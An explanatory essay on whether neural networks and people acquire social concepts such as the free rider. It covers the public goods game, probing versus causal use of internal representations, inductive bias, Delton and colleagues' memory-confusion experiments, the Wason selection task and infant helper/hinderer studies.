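# How trained models come to have human social concepts, and whether they pursue them reliably

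## Having a social concept, using it and pursuing it

People sort one another into kinds, such as cooperators, free riders, cheats and helpers. They do this using social concepts, which most people apply without ever having heard a definition. Artificial neural networks, the computer systems behind chatbots and most other current AI, also develop internal distinctions during training that nobody specified, and some of these resemble human ones. Psychology, philosophy and computer science share the questions of whether the resemblance is deep, where people get such concepts, and what a machine does with one in a situation unlike its training. The free rider, who takes the benefits of a joint effort but chooses not to contribute, is a convenient test case because economists can produce free riding in a laboratory and measure it in tokens.

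A concept is an internal representation that sorts cases into a kind and supports further inferences about them. A ticket barrier sorts people who have paid from people who have not, but the sorting only determines whether the barrier opens. Someone who has the concept of a free rider, and notices that a flatmate always drinks the milk and never buys any, will also expect him to avoid the cleaning. *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* (Margolis and Laurence, 2024) describes stricter accounts. On some, a representation is a concept only if its owner can combine it freely with all their other concepts. Others tie concepts to conscious reasoning and the ability to justify their use. The weaker definition leaves those disputes open, which is useful when asking whether infants and machines have concepts.

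Having the right word is poor evidence of having the concept. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, describe an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of its wolf pictures. They also describe a young child who watches the same quantity of liquid go into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes that the tall glass holds more. The child and an adult share the word "more" but will disagree about the glasses, because the child does not yet have the concept of volume.

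### A round of the public goods game

The standard laboratory setting for free riding is the public goods game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999) ran for *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and decides, at the same time as the others, how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. The experimenters multiply the project's tokens by 1.6 and divide the result equally among all four players, whether or not they paid in. A player's income is

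$$\pi_i = y - g_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j$$

where $y$ is the starting sum (20), $g_i$ is the player's own contribution, $n$ is the number of players, and $a$ is what every player gets back for each token in the project. CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom edition of the experiment, gives the sum behind $a$: 1.6 / 4 = 0.4.

If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and pays each player 80 × 0.4 = 32. If one of them keeps his 20 tokens, the project holds 60 and pays each player 24. The three contributors then end the round with 24 tokens each, and the free rider ends with 24 + 20 = 44.

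| Players who contribute all 20 | Each contributor ends with | Each withholder ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

In every row the withholders do better than the contributors, and each additional withholder makes the group poorer. Both results follow from the size of $a$. A player who puts a token in the project gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so he gains 0.6 by keeping it, whatever the others do. In the project, the token would return 1.6 to the four players in total, so the group loses 0.6 when he keeps it.

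When Fehr and Gächter's players had no way to punish one another, between 53 and 75 percent of them contributed nothing in the tenth and last round. The experimenters then added a second stage, in which players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them points. Each point cut the target's income by ten percent. Assigning points also cost the player who did it, from 1 unit of the game's money for one point to 30 for ten. A player who cares only about his own money and will not meet the same people again should never assign any. Many players did, and they punished someone more heavily the further that person's contribution fell below the group's standard. In groups that stayed together under this rule, 82.5 percent of players contributed their whole endowment in the final round.

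The instructions referred to a "project" and "assigning points" and never mentioned free riding or punishment, so the players brought the concept with them. Exactly what concept they brought is a separate question, because a low contributor is a free rider only if they chose to contribute little. Psychologists have run experiments to find out how much that choice matters.

### Three things a system may do with a concept

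Suppose a neural network sees the four contributions after each round of this game and must forecast the size of the next project. Earlier training gave it an internal representation that distinguishes free riders from contributors, which it can use to answer questions about economics. But its forecasts depend only on the last few totals, so it *represents* who is free riding without using that representation to forecast.

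Suppose the network is now asked which player will withhold next. It names player D, because D has taken a share and contributed nothing for five rounds. The network is *using* the concept to predict, and it could also use it to judge whether D had behaved fairly. Neither use requires the network to prefer one outcome over another, and it would predict just as well in a group where everybody free rides.

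Finally, suppose the network can take tokens away from players and uses this power to reduce the number who free ride. It fines D, and when fines stop working, it tries a warning or leaves D out of the next round. The network is *pursuing* the concept because it chooses acts for their effect on how much free riding there is. A system could also pursue it to increase free riding, by looking for groups generous enough to exploit. The players who paid to punish were acting on the concept, though Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger as much as to any plan.

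A system can reduce free riding without pursuing that goal. For example, a fixed rule that takes five tokens from anyone who contributes fewer than ten may well raise contributions, even though it contains no concept of a free rider. A system can also competently pursue the wrong target, such as something that merely coincided with free riding during its training. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

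The usual tool for finding concepts in a network, called a probe, can show that the network represents a concept but not that it uses it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to tell positive examples of a concept from negative ones. If it does well on new examples, the activity contains information about the concept, but the network may not use that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) constructs a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. The same gap between representation and use also appears in networks that weren't built to show it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the internal features that a probe relied on from those that affected a model's true-or-false answers. Some features affected both, but altering those that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's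 output without changing the model's behaviour.

To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change its representation of the concept and see whether the output changes to match. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes this test on Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when researchers edited this internal representation, the output changed with it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, treats a successful probe only as a source of hypotheses about what a network uses. Showing that a system pursues a concept requires different evidence. The experimenter has to change the situation so that the old actions no longer produce the old result, and see whether the system finds new ones that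 do.

### Two rules that fit the same data

A probe can also detect the wrong property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that instead detects how common a word is, because the two are correlated. The public goods game contains a similar correlation, which misleads learners as well as probes.

A network could be trained on thousands of rounds in which the free rider is marked, and two rules could fit them all: the free rider is the player who contributed least, or the player who ended the round richest. If everyone starts with 20 tokens, both rules always identify the same player, because all four players receive the same payment from the project and their incomes differ only by what they kept. The rules canediverge if player A starts with 60 tokens and the others with 20. Suppose A contributes 30, B and C contribute 20 each, and D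 contributes nothing. The project then holds 70 tokens and pays everyone 28, so A ends with 58, D with 48, and B and C with 28 each. D is the free rider under the contribution rule, but under the income rule it is A, who contributed the most.

No number of extra rounds of the earlier kind would have settled which rule the network had learned. Which rule it learns depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. This bias can come from the network's architecture (how its parts connect), the training objective, or the procedure that adjusts the network. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, stress that in large networks these biases mostly work as soft constraints, which make some rules easier to learn than others but exclude very little.

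Futrell and Mahowald take a real case from grammar. To turn "The dog can bark" into a question, a learner could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give the same result on simple sentences like this one, but they differ on "The dog that can swim will bark", where only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives correct English ("Will the dog that can swim bark?"). Futrell and Mahowald report that networks in a 2018 study learned the rule based on word order, while in a 2025 study a different and more realistic training objective, on the same dataset, led models to the rule based on sentence structure. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer what a network learns, but also a little worrying, because both networks would have looked equally good on the simple sentences.

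### What training targets and what it leaves alone

*The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) explains how neural networks learn. A network is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with a target, measures the error, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it. This method is called gradient descent. The source of the target varies. For a language model, most of the training consists of predicting the next word (or fragment of a word) in a document. The target is the word that actually comes next, so nobody has to label anything. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The score may arrive only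 at the end of a long series of moves, as in chess, with no indication of which moves earned it.

Explicit training on a concept uses labels or rewards that name or target the concept itself. What it means to lack such training differs at each of these stages. A model learning to predict text isn't given the task of recognising free riders, but it reads the words "free rider" many times, often next to an explanation. CORE Econ's public teaching page, for example, includes a question about what a free rider is and worked incomes for the game. Learning to predict such pages well is close to being taught the concept, even if no one planned it. In fine-tuning, training on examples of the question "which player is free riding?" is explicit, while training on polite replies to customers is not. In reinforcement learning, a reward for catching free riders is explicit training. A reward for the model's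 own tokens in a game against other players is not, although keeping track of who withholds may help the model earn a score that doesn't directly measure it.

"Nobody trained it to" is therefore a weak claim about a language model and a much stronger one about a network that has only played games and never been trained on text. The language model may have taken the concept from people who had already formed it and written it down, whereas the game-playing network would have had to form it from what the other players did.

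### Nativism and empiricism

Children face the learner's problem too. Their experience fits many rules, and they settle on roughly the ones other people use. Nativists and empiricists disagree about what children start with. In Cain's blunt version, from *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, a nativist about some body of concepts holds that it is part of the mind's initial state, or develops from that state without needing input from the environment. An empiricist holds that people acquire it from experience.

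Hardly anyone still treats genes and upbringing as rival explanations of the mind. Marcus (2018), writing as a nativist in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, says that virtually everyone now accepts that the two work together. Much of what he and other nativists consider innate consists of mechanisms for learning, the best known being Noam Chomsky's proposed device for acquiring language. Empiricists also need to assume some innate ability to learn, because a mind without one could never acquire it. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Making sense of domain specificity*, conclude that both camps accept that some structure is innate and that people learn many, if not most, of their psychological traits.

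The remaining dispute is over the contents of the unlearned stock, which Margolis and Laurence call the acquisition base. Empiricists think it contains little beyond sensory and motor representations and a few general-purpose learning mechanisms. Nativists (Margolis and Laurence prefer "rationalists") think it also contains abstract representations and learning mechanisms specific to a domain such as number, language or social exchange. A view is more nativist the more it adds to the empiricist's base and the more closely the additions match the concept in question. For example, Margolis and Laurence count a theory on which children have an innate mechanism specifically for moral norms as more nativist than one on which they have a mechanism for norms of every kind, including table manners.

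Accounts of how people come to have the concept of a free rider can also be ordered from most to least specific. The most specific account is that evolution has equipped people with a mechanism for spotting free riders in particular. A broader account is that the mechanism deals with social exchange in general, and a still broader one is that it deals with agents and their goals. The broadest is that people have only a general ability to find patterns, and the concept of a free rider is one of many things they learn with it.

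Neural networks start near the bottom of that ladder. Rothschild observes that a new network holds almost no information about the tasks ahead of it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that it is still not a blank slate, since networks with different architectures can generalise differently from the same data, and their general-purpose biases explain much of what they learn. The paper suggests that moderate nativists and moderate empiricists could agree on a position between the two views.

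## What the human concept of a free rider contains

Nativists and empiricists both have to explain how people come to have the concept of a free rider, and how hard that is depends on what the concept contains. Anyone who could see the contributions could learn a concept that only picked out low contributors, but one that depends on why someone contributed little would be harder to learn, because motives are hidden. Delton, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *The Psychosemantics of Free Riding*, ran six experiments to find out which concept people have. Participants treated men as free riders only if they could have contributed and chose not to, and excused men who had tried but brought back just as little.

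### Why cooperators need to recognise free riders

The experiments grew out of an argument about evolution. It concerns a population in which some individuals always contribute to joint efforts and the rest never do. As in the public goods game, those who never contribute end up with more, and here they also leave more offspring. Over the generations, the contributors dwindle and the joint efforts stop. The argument doesn't require individuals to calculate anything, and biologists also apply it to bacteria.

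Contributing can survive if it is conditional. Over repeated encounters, individuals who cooperate with other cooperators, and who avoid, exclude or punish free riders, can do better than the free riders do. But punishing free riders is a burden, so each cooperator does best by leaving it to the others, and anyone who does so is free riding on the punishers. *Punitive sentiment as an anti-free rider psychological device* (Price, Cosmides and Tooby, 2002) describes this problem. Theorists had proposed several solutions by 2002 but had not agreed on one. Whatever the solution, conditional cooperators need some way to tell free riders from other cooperators.

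People trying to identify free riders can miss one or mistake a cooperator for one. Delton and colleagues argue that the second mistake usually does more harm. A free rider who escapes notice will probably withhold again and be noticed then. A cooperator who is wrongly accused is likely to withdraw, and then both sides lose what they would have gained by working together.

Suppose Jack and Jill play a two-person version of the public goods game for ten rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and the same multiplier of 1.6. If both contribute everything, each earns 32 per round. If neither contributes, each earns 20. If only one does, the contributor earns 16 and the other earns 36. If Jill is a free rider and Jack trusts her for one round before giving up, he earns 16 + 9 × 20 = 196, only 4 tokens less than if he had never contributed. If Jill is a cooperator and Jack wrongly withholds in the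 first round, he earns 36. But if she then stops contributing and neither contributes after that, he ends with 36 + 9 × 20 = 216, which is 104 less than the 320 he would have earned if both had contributed in every round.

The gap depends on how long they play. In a single round, Jack would gain 4 tokens by misjudging her. For repeated encounters, Delton and colleagues cite computer simulations in which selection favoured agents that let many free riders go unaccused to avoid making false accusations.

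Innocent failures to contribute would also have been common among the hunter-gatherers in whom the concept supposedly evolved. Ache men in Paraguay return with nothing from four hunts in ten, and illness or injury can keep a forager at home for weeks or months. If every failure to contribute counted as free riding, almost everyone would eventually be considered a free rider.

### Four possible rules

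Delton and colleagues compare four rules that people might use to sort one another. Their own proposal, the free rider strategy rule, follows from the evolutionary argument. Under this rule, a member of a joint effort is a free rider if he intentionally fails to contribute even though others are contributing. To count as intentional, the failure must be an attempt to keep the benefit for himself or to avoid the burden of producing it. Someone who stops contributing because the rest of the group has stopped is not a free rider.

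Under the return rate rule, only the contributions received matter, so anyone who fails to contribute is a free rider. In a relative version, a free rider is anyone who contributes less than the others. Delton and colleagues derive both versions from reinforcement learning and from theories of self-interested choice, in which only payoffs matter. Under the moral violator rule, free riding has no special status, and everyone who intentionally does wrong is classed as immoral. The arbitrary categorisation rule is the most general. Under it, any two sets of people count as separate kinds if they differ in any noticeable way.

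### Finding categories in memory errors

Delton and colleagues used the memory confusion protocol because asking participants who was free riding would have told them what to look for. Psychologists had used the protocol since 1978 to find out when people sort others by sex or race. In its usual form, participants see who said what and later try to match the statements to the speakers. If they confuse two women with each other more often than they confuse a woman with a man, they have been sorting the speakers by sex.

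In the 2012 version, participants read about a group of men stranded on an island. Some were badly injured, and the other eight agreed to look for food and share it with everyone. For each of five days in the story, participants saw a photograph of each of the eight for ten seconds, with a one-sentence description of what he did that day. On three of the days, he brought food back to camp. On the other two, the men's behaviour differed in the way the experiment was testing. In Study 1, for example, four men secretly ate the food they had found and four lost theirs by accident. A computer randomly matched the faces to the behaviours.

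After a short unrelated task came a memory test that nobody had mentioned. All eight photographs appeared on the screen with one caption at a time, and participants clicked on the man who had done it. They were wrong on about three captions in four, which suits the method, because only the errors count. Attributing one food-eater's act to another food-eater is a within-category error ($W$), and attributing it to a man who lost his food is a between-category error ($B$). There are three ways to make the first error and four ways to make the second, so the score scales the second down:

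$$\text{categorisation score} = W - \tfrac{3}{4}B$$

Sixteen of the 40 captions distinguish the two groups of men. Someone guessing at random would on average get two right, make six within-category errors and eight between-category errors, and score 6 − 6 = 0. A group average reliably above zero means that participants sorted the men into two groups, although the instructions only asked them to form impressions.

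Because the score doesn't show what the two groups are, participants also rated each man on scales from 1 to 7, including how much punishment he deserved, how trustworthy and selfish he was, and how willing they would be to have him on their team. Delton and colleagues expected free riders to stand out on all of these scales.

### What the six experiments found

The columns of this table show the contrasts between the men, and the last row shows what participants did.

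| Rule | Ate food or lost it | Lost food or lost a watch | Lost food or never found any | Ate food, or stole or attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider strategy | two kinds | no free riders | one kind | two kinds |
| Return rate | one kind | two kinds, one of them free riders | one kind | depends on food delivered |
| Moral violator | two kinds | one kind | one kind | one kind |
| Arbitrary categorisation | two kinds | two kinds | two kinds | two kinds |
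| Result | two kinds | two kinds, neither of them free riders | one kind | two kinds |

In Study 1, 74 undergraduates judged eight men who had each failed to deliver food on two days out of five. Participants still distinguished the men who ate the food from those who lost it, with an effect size of r = 0.70 (0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum). They thought the eaters deserved more punishment (4.06 against 3.12) and trusted them less (3.37 against 4.43), but considered them no less competent. Participants who saw a larger difference in intent between the two groups also distinguished them more strongly.

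The eaters had also gotten an extra meal, so participants might have been tracking who gained the most. Study 2 ruled this out by showing its 60 participants men who came back with nothing, either because they had napped instead of searching or because they had searched hard without success. The effect was almost identical, at r = 0.69, and the idle men attracted the same kind of distrust as the eaters.

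Study 3 reversed the design by keeping intentions the same and varying the contributions. Some men lost food on two of the five days, while others always delivered their food but lost a personal item such as a watch. The 59 participants still sorted the men into these two groups, nearly as strongly as before (r = 0.65). But they rated the groups the same for trustworthiness and selfishness, and almost the same for deserved punishment (2.57 and 2.56). Delton and colleagues conclude that participants were sorting by competence, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference in rated competence was small (r = 0.22) and not significant at the usual threshold. There is much stronger evidence that participants did not see men who lost food by accident as free riders.

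In Study 4, 67 participants compared men who had lost their food with men who had never found any. The study reused the captions that had produced strong sorting in the first two studies, but now nobody was shirking, and there was no significant sorting (r = 0.18). The sample may have been too small to detect a small effect. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because participants made about as many errors as in the other experiments.

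The last two experiments compared the free riders with other wrongdoers. Study 5A (64 participants) used men who attacked others without provocation, and Study 5B (66 participants) used men who stole from the group's supplies. Participants separated free riders from attackers (r = 0.49) and from thieves (r = 0.50). They judged the attackers more harshly than the free riders, but they trusted the free riders less than the thieves and considered them more selfish. The separation from attackers may partly reflect a difference in food contributed, because the attackers brought their food back while the free riders ate theirs, and Study 3 had already shown that participants sort by how much food arrives.

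Participants might also have been ranking the men by how badly they had behaved, with no separate category for free riders. In a supplement, Delton and colleagues checked whether participants who saw larger differences in aggressiveness, selfishness and so on also sorted more strongly, and found no significant correlations. This counts against the ranking explanation but doesn't exclude it, since none of the thirteen ratings directly measured how wrong participants thought the behaviour was. It is also unclear how narrow the category is. Earlier researchers had argued that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats in two-party exchanges, and Delton and colleagues leave open whether "cheat" and "free rider" are the same concept.

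### The unwilling and the unable

The first two studies matter most for a child or a neural network learning the concept. They show that people distinguish those who are unwilling to contribute from those who are unable to, even when both contribute the same amount. Even a long record of contributions doesn't show which is which. In the standard public goods game, a low contribution is always a choice, so a network trained only on such games could label whoever gives least a free rider and make no mistakes. The same rule would mislabel a player whose tokens were lost on the way to the project. Researchers can test whether a learner makes the distinction by describing two people who deliver equally little for different reasons and asking which one is free riding.

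People also make the distinction outside the laboratory. Delton and colleagues cite fieldwork by Price among the Shuar of Ecuador, who had cleared a field together to grow sugar cane for sale. The workers excused absences caused by illness. They kept accurate track of who had deliberately stayed away, and the more days someone had deliberately missed, the more the others wanted to punish him.

Delton and colleagues define a free rider as someone who takes part in a joint effort, benefits from it, and intentionally fails to contribute in order to exploit the others. None of the six experiments varied whether the others were contributing, so the requirement that they contribute is still supported only by the evolutionary argument. It is also unsettled whether people who would lose by contributing count as free riders. Price and colleagues had earlier proposed that someone is a free rider only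 if he could have helped without giving up far more than his share of the benefit. They suspected that people in fairly equal groups follow this lenient definition, but that powerful members with an interest in the project switch to a harsher one.

### People who opt out

Someone may also decline to contribute before there is any benefit to take. By the definition above, he isn't yet a free rider, and Price and colleagues explicitly exempted people who take no benefit. *Merely Opting Out of a Public Good Is Moralized* (Delton, Nemirow and colleagues, 2013) found in nine studies that people condemn him anyway, particularly when he could take the benefit later.

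In the first study, 107 undergraduates considered a scenario about a car wash to raise money for a hiking trip. In one version, the proceeds would reduce the cost for every hiker, and in the other, only those who had washed cars would get the money. Nobody had yet washed a car or received any money. Participants rated staying at home as more wrong when the proceeds were for everyone (4.36 against 3.39 on a seven-point scale). In a later study with real money, participants who contributed to the common pot spent an average of 2.42 of their 5 spare tokens on punishing a non-contributor if he could share in the pot, and 1.70 if he could not.

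Four further studies, with a total of 668 participants, varied the chance that a man called Alan would later help himself to fertiliser that other members of his gardening club had bought. Participants scored his refusal to pay at 2.83 for wrongness when he had rated the fertiliser as useless, and at 4.42 when he had rated it as highly as everyone else did. Increasing the number of bags he could take made no difference, perhaps because participants already thought he would almost certainly take some.

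Condemnation therefore rises with the expected risk of free riding, but that risk cannot explain all of it. Participants disapproved of staying at home, and paid to punish non-contributors, even when non-contributors could take nothing. The studies also measured blame, not whether participants classed someone as a free rider, so people may blame a likely free rider without yet counting him as one.

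Pan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental Patterns in Cooperative Contexts*, found that children treat non-contributors more leniently if those players protect their own property. In their game, four players had to protect their tokens from thieving mice. Each player could pay towards a large fence for everyone, pay for a small fence around their own tokens, or pay nothing and hope that the others would build the large one. The researchers asked 141 Chinese children aged five to ten how many of each player's four gifts they would take away. The children took about 1.6 gifts from free riders, who had paid nothing, whether those players had started rich or poor. They took 0.6 to 0.8 from players who had built their own fence, close to what they took from cooperators.

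The 2013 paper also relies on the losses that errors cause, but uses them to explain suspicion rather than leniency. People who wrongly condemn someone for opting out lose little, perhaps some time and effort, while letting free riders pass could destroy the whole project. The two papers are compatible, because the man who lost his food was a good partner whom the group could drive away, whereas the group has little to lose by driving away the man who opts out. Delton and colleagues (2013) accept that people can lose a lot by condemning a long-term associate. Still, if the expected losses can justify either leniency or suspicion depending on the situation, a successful prediction is only as good as the estimate of those losses.

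### Why content does not settle origin

The participants in the 2012 experiments were students at a Californian university. They had grown up with household chores, team sports and group projects, and with parents and teachers who asked whether they had done something on purpose. The experiments show what the adult concept contains, but they cannot by themselves show that it is innate.

Delton and colleagues argue that the free rider concept comes from an evolved mechanism because it closely fits the problem of free riding, and biologists identify adaptations partly by how precisely they fit a problem. In the experiments, participants applied the concept only to men who kept a benefit or avoided a burden. They distrusted those men and wanted to punish them, and they did all this without prompting. The evolutionary argument had predicted this pattern, while the more general theories that Delton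 and colleagues considered had not.

But the losses that are supposed to have shaped the concept over generations also happen to individuals, who can learn from them. Someone who denounces a sick flatmate for neglecting the cleaning may lose a good flatmate. The fact that people use the concept without being prompted doesn't favour evolution over learning either. Fluent readers recognise a printed word without trying to, and writing is far too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading it.

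The experiments count against the simplest kind of learning, in which people track only how much each person delivers. A better learner would ask why a delivery had failed, because laziness is likely to recur and a torn bag isn't. Delton and colleagues consider a version of this idea, in which people use intentions to predict future contributions. They reply that past contributions should then predict future ones even better, but participants in Study 3 were just as willing to work with men who had lost food as with men who hadn't. This reply is not decisive, because a learner who put those losses down to chance would expect both groups to do equally well in future and would have given the same ratings.

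*Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports that early studies supported a specialised mechanism for remembering cheats, while more recent ones favour a more flexible one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens (2011) had people play repeatedly against computer partners and found that they best remembered whichever type was rarer, cheats or cooperators. These studies tested memory for partners rather than how people categorise them, so they don't contradict the 2012 results. They are still a reason for caution, because an effect that looks specific to cheats can come from a general tendency to remember the unusual.

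Some evidence from young children, who have had less time to learn, is suggestive. *Merit overrules theory of mind when young children share resources with others* cites findings that three-year-olds share less with a potential partner who chose to do something else, and that four- and five-year-olds punish free riders. *Preschoolers are sensitive to free riding in a public goods game* (Vogelsang, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) found that children contributed less after a disappointing round, though they may have been reacting to their own poor result rather than to anyone's motives.

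The evidence is less clear on whether such young children excuse people who are unable to contribute. In the study of merit, preschoolers worked alongside a puppet that kept naming pictures wrongly, and they gave it a smaller reward because of its poor performance. They may have thought it should have known the answers, because it had been present while they practised. Pan and colleagues cite research in which children between four and eight came to rely more on intentions and less on outcomes in their moral judgements. The part of the concept that distinguishes people who are unwilling to contribute from those who are unable to may therefore take years to appear. This would fit either slow learning or an innate ability that matures late.

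## Nativist and empiricist accounts of where social concepts come from

One reason nativists doubt that people learn about cheats and free riders from scratch is that learning takes time and, as Cain notes, can be very dangerous when survival depends on the lesson. Anyone who had to be exploited many times before understanding exploitation would have fared badly. Empiricists can point to the long human childhood, during which adults feed and protect children who have little to do except learn. Both arguments are too general to settle where any one concept comes from. Much of the dispute has therefore been about two experiments, one with cards and one with wooden shapes on a hill.

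### Four cards

In the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966, participants look for violations of a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, used an abstract version about school records, in which a student with a D rating must have documents marked with code 3. Each of four cards has a rating on one side and a code on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7, and the participant has to say which cards need turning over. The answer is D and 7, because only a D with a code other than 3 breaks the rule. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. Cosmides cites earlier work in which 4 to 10 percent of participants got it right.

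The task is much easier when people play a bouncer enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 20. The cards now show beer, Coke, 25 and 16, and most people realise they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. The logic hasn't changed, so the improvement must come from what the rule is about.

Cosmides explains it by the demands of social exchange, in which people receive a benefit on condition that they give something up or meet a requirement. A cheat takes the benefit without meeting the condition. She argues that exchange couldn't have evolved among creatures that couldn't detect cheats, because they would have kept giving and got nothing back. Natural selection should therefore have given people a procedure for finding cheats, which checks anyone who has taken the benefit and anyone who hasn't met the condition. In the bar, those happen to be the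 logically correct cards to check.

But students already know about under-age drinking and might remember cases of it, so Cosmides invented rules from fictional cultures. One was that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattooed face. This rule appeared with the same wording in two stories. In one, cassava root was a rationed benefit, and men needed the tattoo to get it. In the other, men with tattoos just lived in a different place from men without them, and perhaps everyone ate what was available nearby.

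She also reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". The logically correct choice is now to check the man with the tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava. Someone looking for cheats would check the other two, the man without a tattoo and the man who is eating cassava. Each of the four experiments had 24 Harvard students, and the table gives the percentage who chose each pair of cards.

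| Rule | Logically correct pair | Pair that could expose a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange, original order (two experiments) | 75 and 71 | the same cards |
| Exchange, reversed (two experiments) | 4 and 0 | 67 and 75 |
| Unfamiliar rule without an exchange (four) | 12 to 25 | – |
| Abstract rule (four) | 12 to 33 | – |
| Familiar rule about travel (four) | 38 to 58 | – |

The reversed rule is the most informative, because participants who were merely reasoning more logically about exchanges would have chosen the opposite cards. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993) replicated the basic effect in the first of its four experiments, which had 760 participants in total.

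These results concern how adults reason, and Cosmides says they do not test how the ability develops. She argues separately that general-purpose learning is an unlikely source of the ability. People hear far more descriptions and causal claims than offers of exchange, and many of those claims are false, but this experience doesn't make them good at looking for counterexamples. Most exchanges go as they should, so experience ought to teach people to look for compliance rather than cheating. People also can't learn what cheating is from examples unless they can already tell which episodes are examples.

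Empiricists can answer this last argument by saying that other people point the examples out. A child who takes two turns on the swing will soon hear that it isn't fair. People can also learn quickly from rare events that hurt, and most don't need many burns to become careful around stoves. Empiricists have a harder time explaining why people learn so little about finding false descriptions from so much experience of them. They need to say what makes rules of exchange special without appealing to an evolved mechanism.

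### Other explanations of the card results

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a schema for permission from everyday experience of rules. According to the schema, anyone who takes a certain action must first satisfy some precondition, so it makes sense to check whoever has acted and whoever hasn't satisfied the precondition. An exchange is a special case in which the action is taking the benefit. When Cheng and Holyoak presented the schema without specifics such as beer or cassava, 61 percent of participants chose the right cards, compared with 19 percent for a rule about letters and numbers.

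Cosmides responded by testing permission rules that didn't ration a benefit. One rule assigned pupils to a school according to the town they lived in. In one story, the school was a good one that the town's residents had paid for through higher taxes, and in the other, the rule only helped officials with planning. In two experiments of this kind, 75 to 80 percent of participants chose the right cards when there was a benefit to be earned, compared with 30 to 45 percent when there wasn't. A general permission schema should have worked equally well in both cases. People could still have learned a narrower schema for exchange, though Cosmides asks why learning would stop there when other kinds of permission are so common. One possible reason is that people lose more by overlooking a cheat than by overlooking someone at the wrong school.

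*A cheater-detection module?* attributes the effect to a difference between kinds of rule. People usually fail with descriptions ("if P, then Q") but succeed with rules about what someone must do ("if P, then must Q"). The word "must" alone can't explain this, because Cosmides's cassava rule included it in both stories, and success still fell from 75 to 21 percent when the story had no exchange. Her planning rule for schools also stated a requirement, and most participants failed on it. The distinction between describing and requiring probably explains part of the effect, but not why benefits make such a difference.

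Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a more general explanation in 1995. They proposed that participants use the ordinary process of working out what a speaker means, and check whatever consequences of the rule come to mind first. Most rules bring to mind cases that fit them, but some make sense mainly as a denial that a certain case exists, and people then look for that case. One of their examples was "If a woman has a child, she has had sex", in a story about a sect suspected of artificially inseminating virgins. The story makes the reader think of virgin mothers, and most participants correctly chose to check the woman with a child and the woman who had never had sex, though the rule describes a fact and doesn't involve an exchange. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that relevance alone could not explain a range of effects that theories of specialised mechanisms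 had predicted.

An even simpler explanation may be that people have a poor grasp of "if" and "then" but do well with any rule that makes everyday sense, because they already know what it is for. Most people could guess a rule about alcohol and teenagers before hearing it. They could not guess a rule about Boston and the subway, even though both are familiar. This would explain why familiarity alone helps so little. It also predicts that people would do well on a rule against touching a hot stove, which has nothing to do with cheating.

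The stove example is a poor test, however, because Fiddick and colleagues already propose a second specialised mechanism for managing hazards. A fairer test would use a rule that makes obvious sense but involves neither danger nor exchange, such as the one about virgin mothers. Success on such rules shows that people don't need a cheater-detection mechanism to solve the task, though they may still have one. The cassava rule is also a problem for the everyday-sense explanation, because nobody knew its purpose beforehand, although the story supplied one that any reader would recognise.

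In later experiments, Cosmides and her colleagues found that people were worse at spotting violations that could only have been innocent mistakes. This matches what Delton and colleagues found about free riders, and an account based on logic or wording would not predict it. The card experiments are good evidence that adults pay special attention to people who deliberately take what they haven't earned, but much weaker evidence that this attention comes from a separate mechanism.

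The evolutionary premise is also disputed. Cain reports that Kim Sterelny and Michael Tomasello doubt that cheating was a serious problem for early humans, who lived in small, close-knit bands and depended on one another. If there was little opportunity or motive to cheat, natural selection was unlikely to produce a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats.

### Helpers and hinderers

Nativists have a better argument if a concept appears before children could have learned it. Philosophers call this a poverty of the stimulus argument, because nativists claim that the child's experience (the stimulus) is too poor to explain what the child knows. The best-known evidence of this kind about social concepts is a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom.

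Infants of six and ten months watched a wooden shape with large eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In some scenes, a second shape pushed it up, and in others, a third shape pushed it back down. When researchers then offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants also preferred a helper to a neutral shape, and a neutral shape to a hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering. When the object on the hill had no eyes and didn't move by itself, they showed no preference between the shape that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down.
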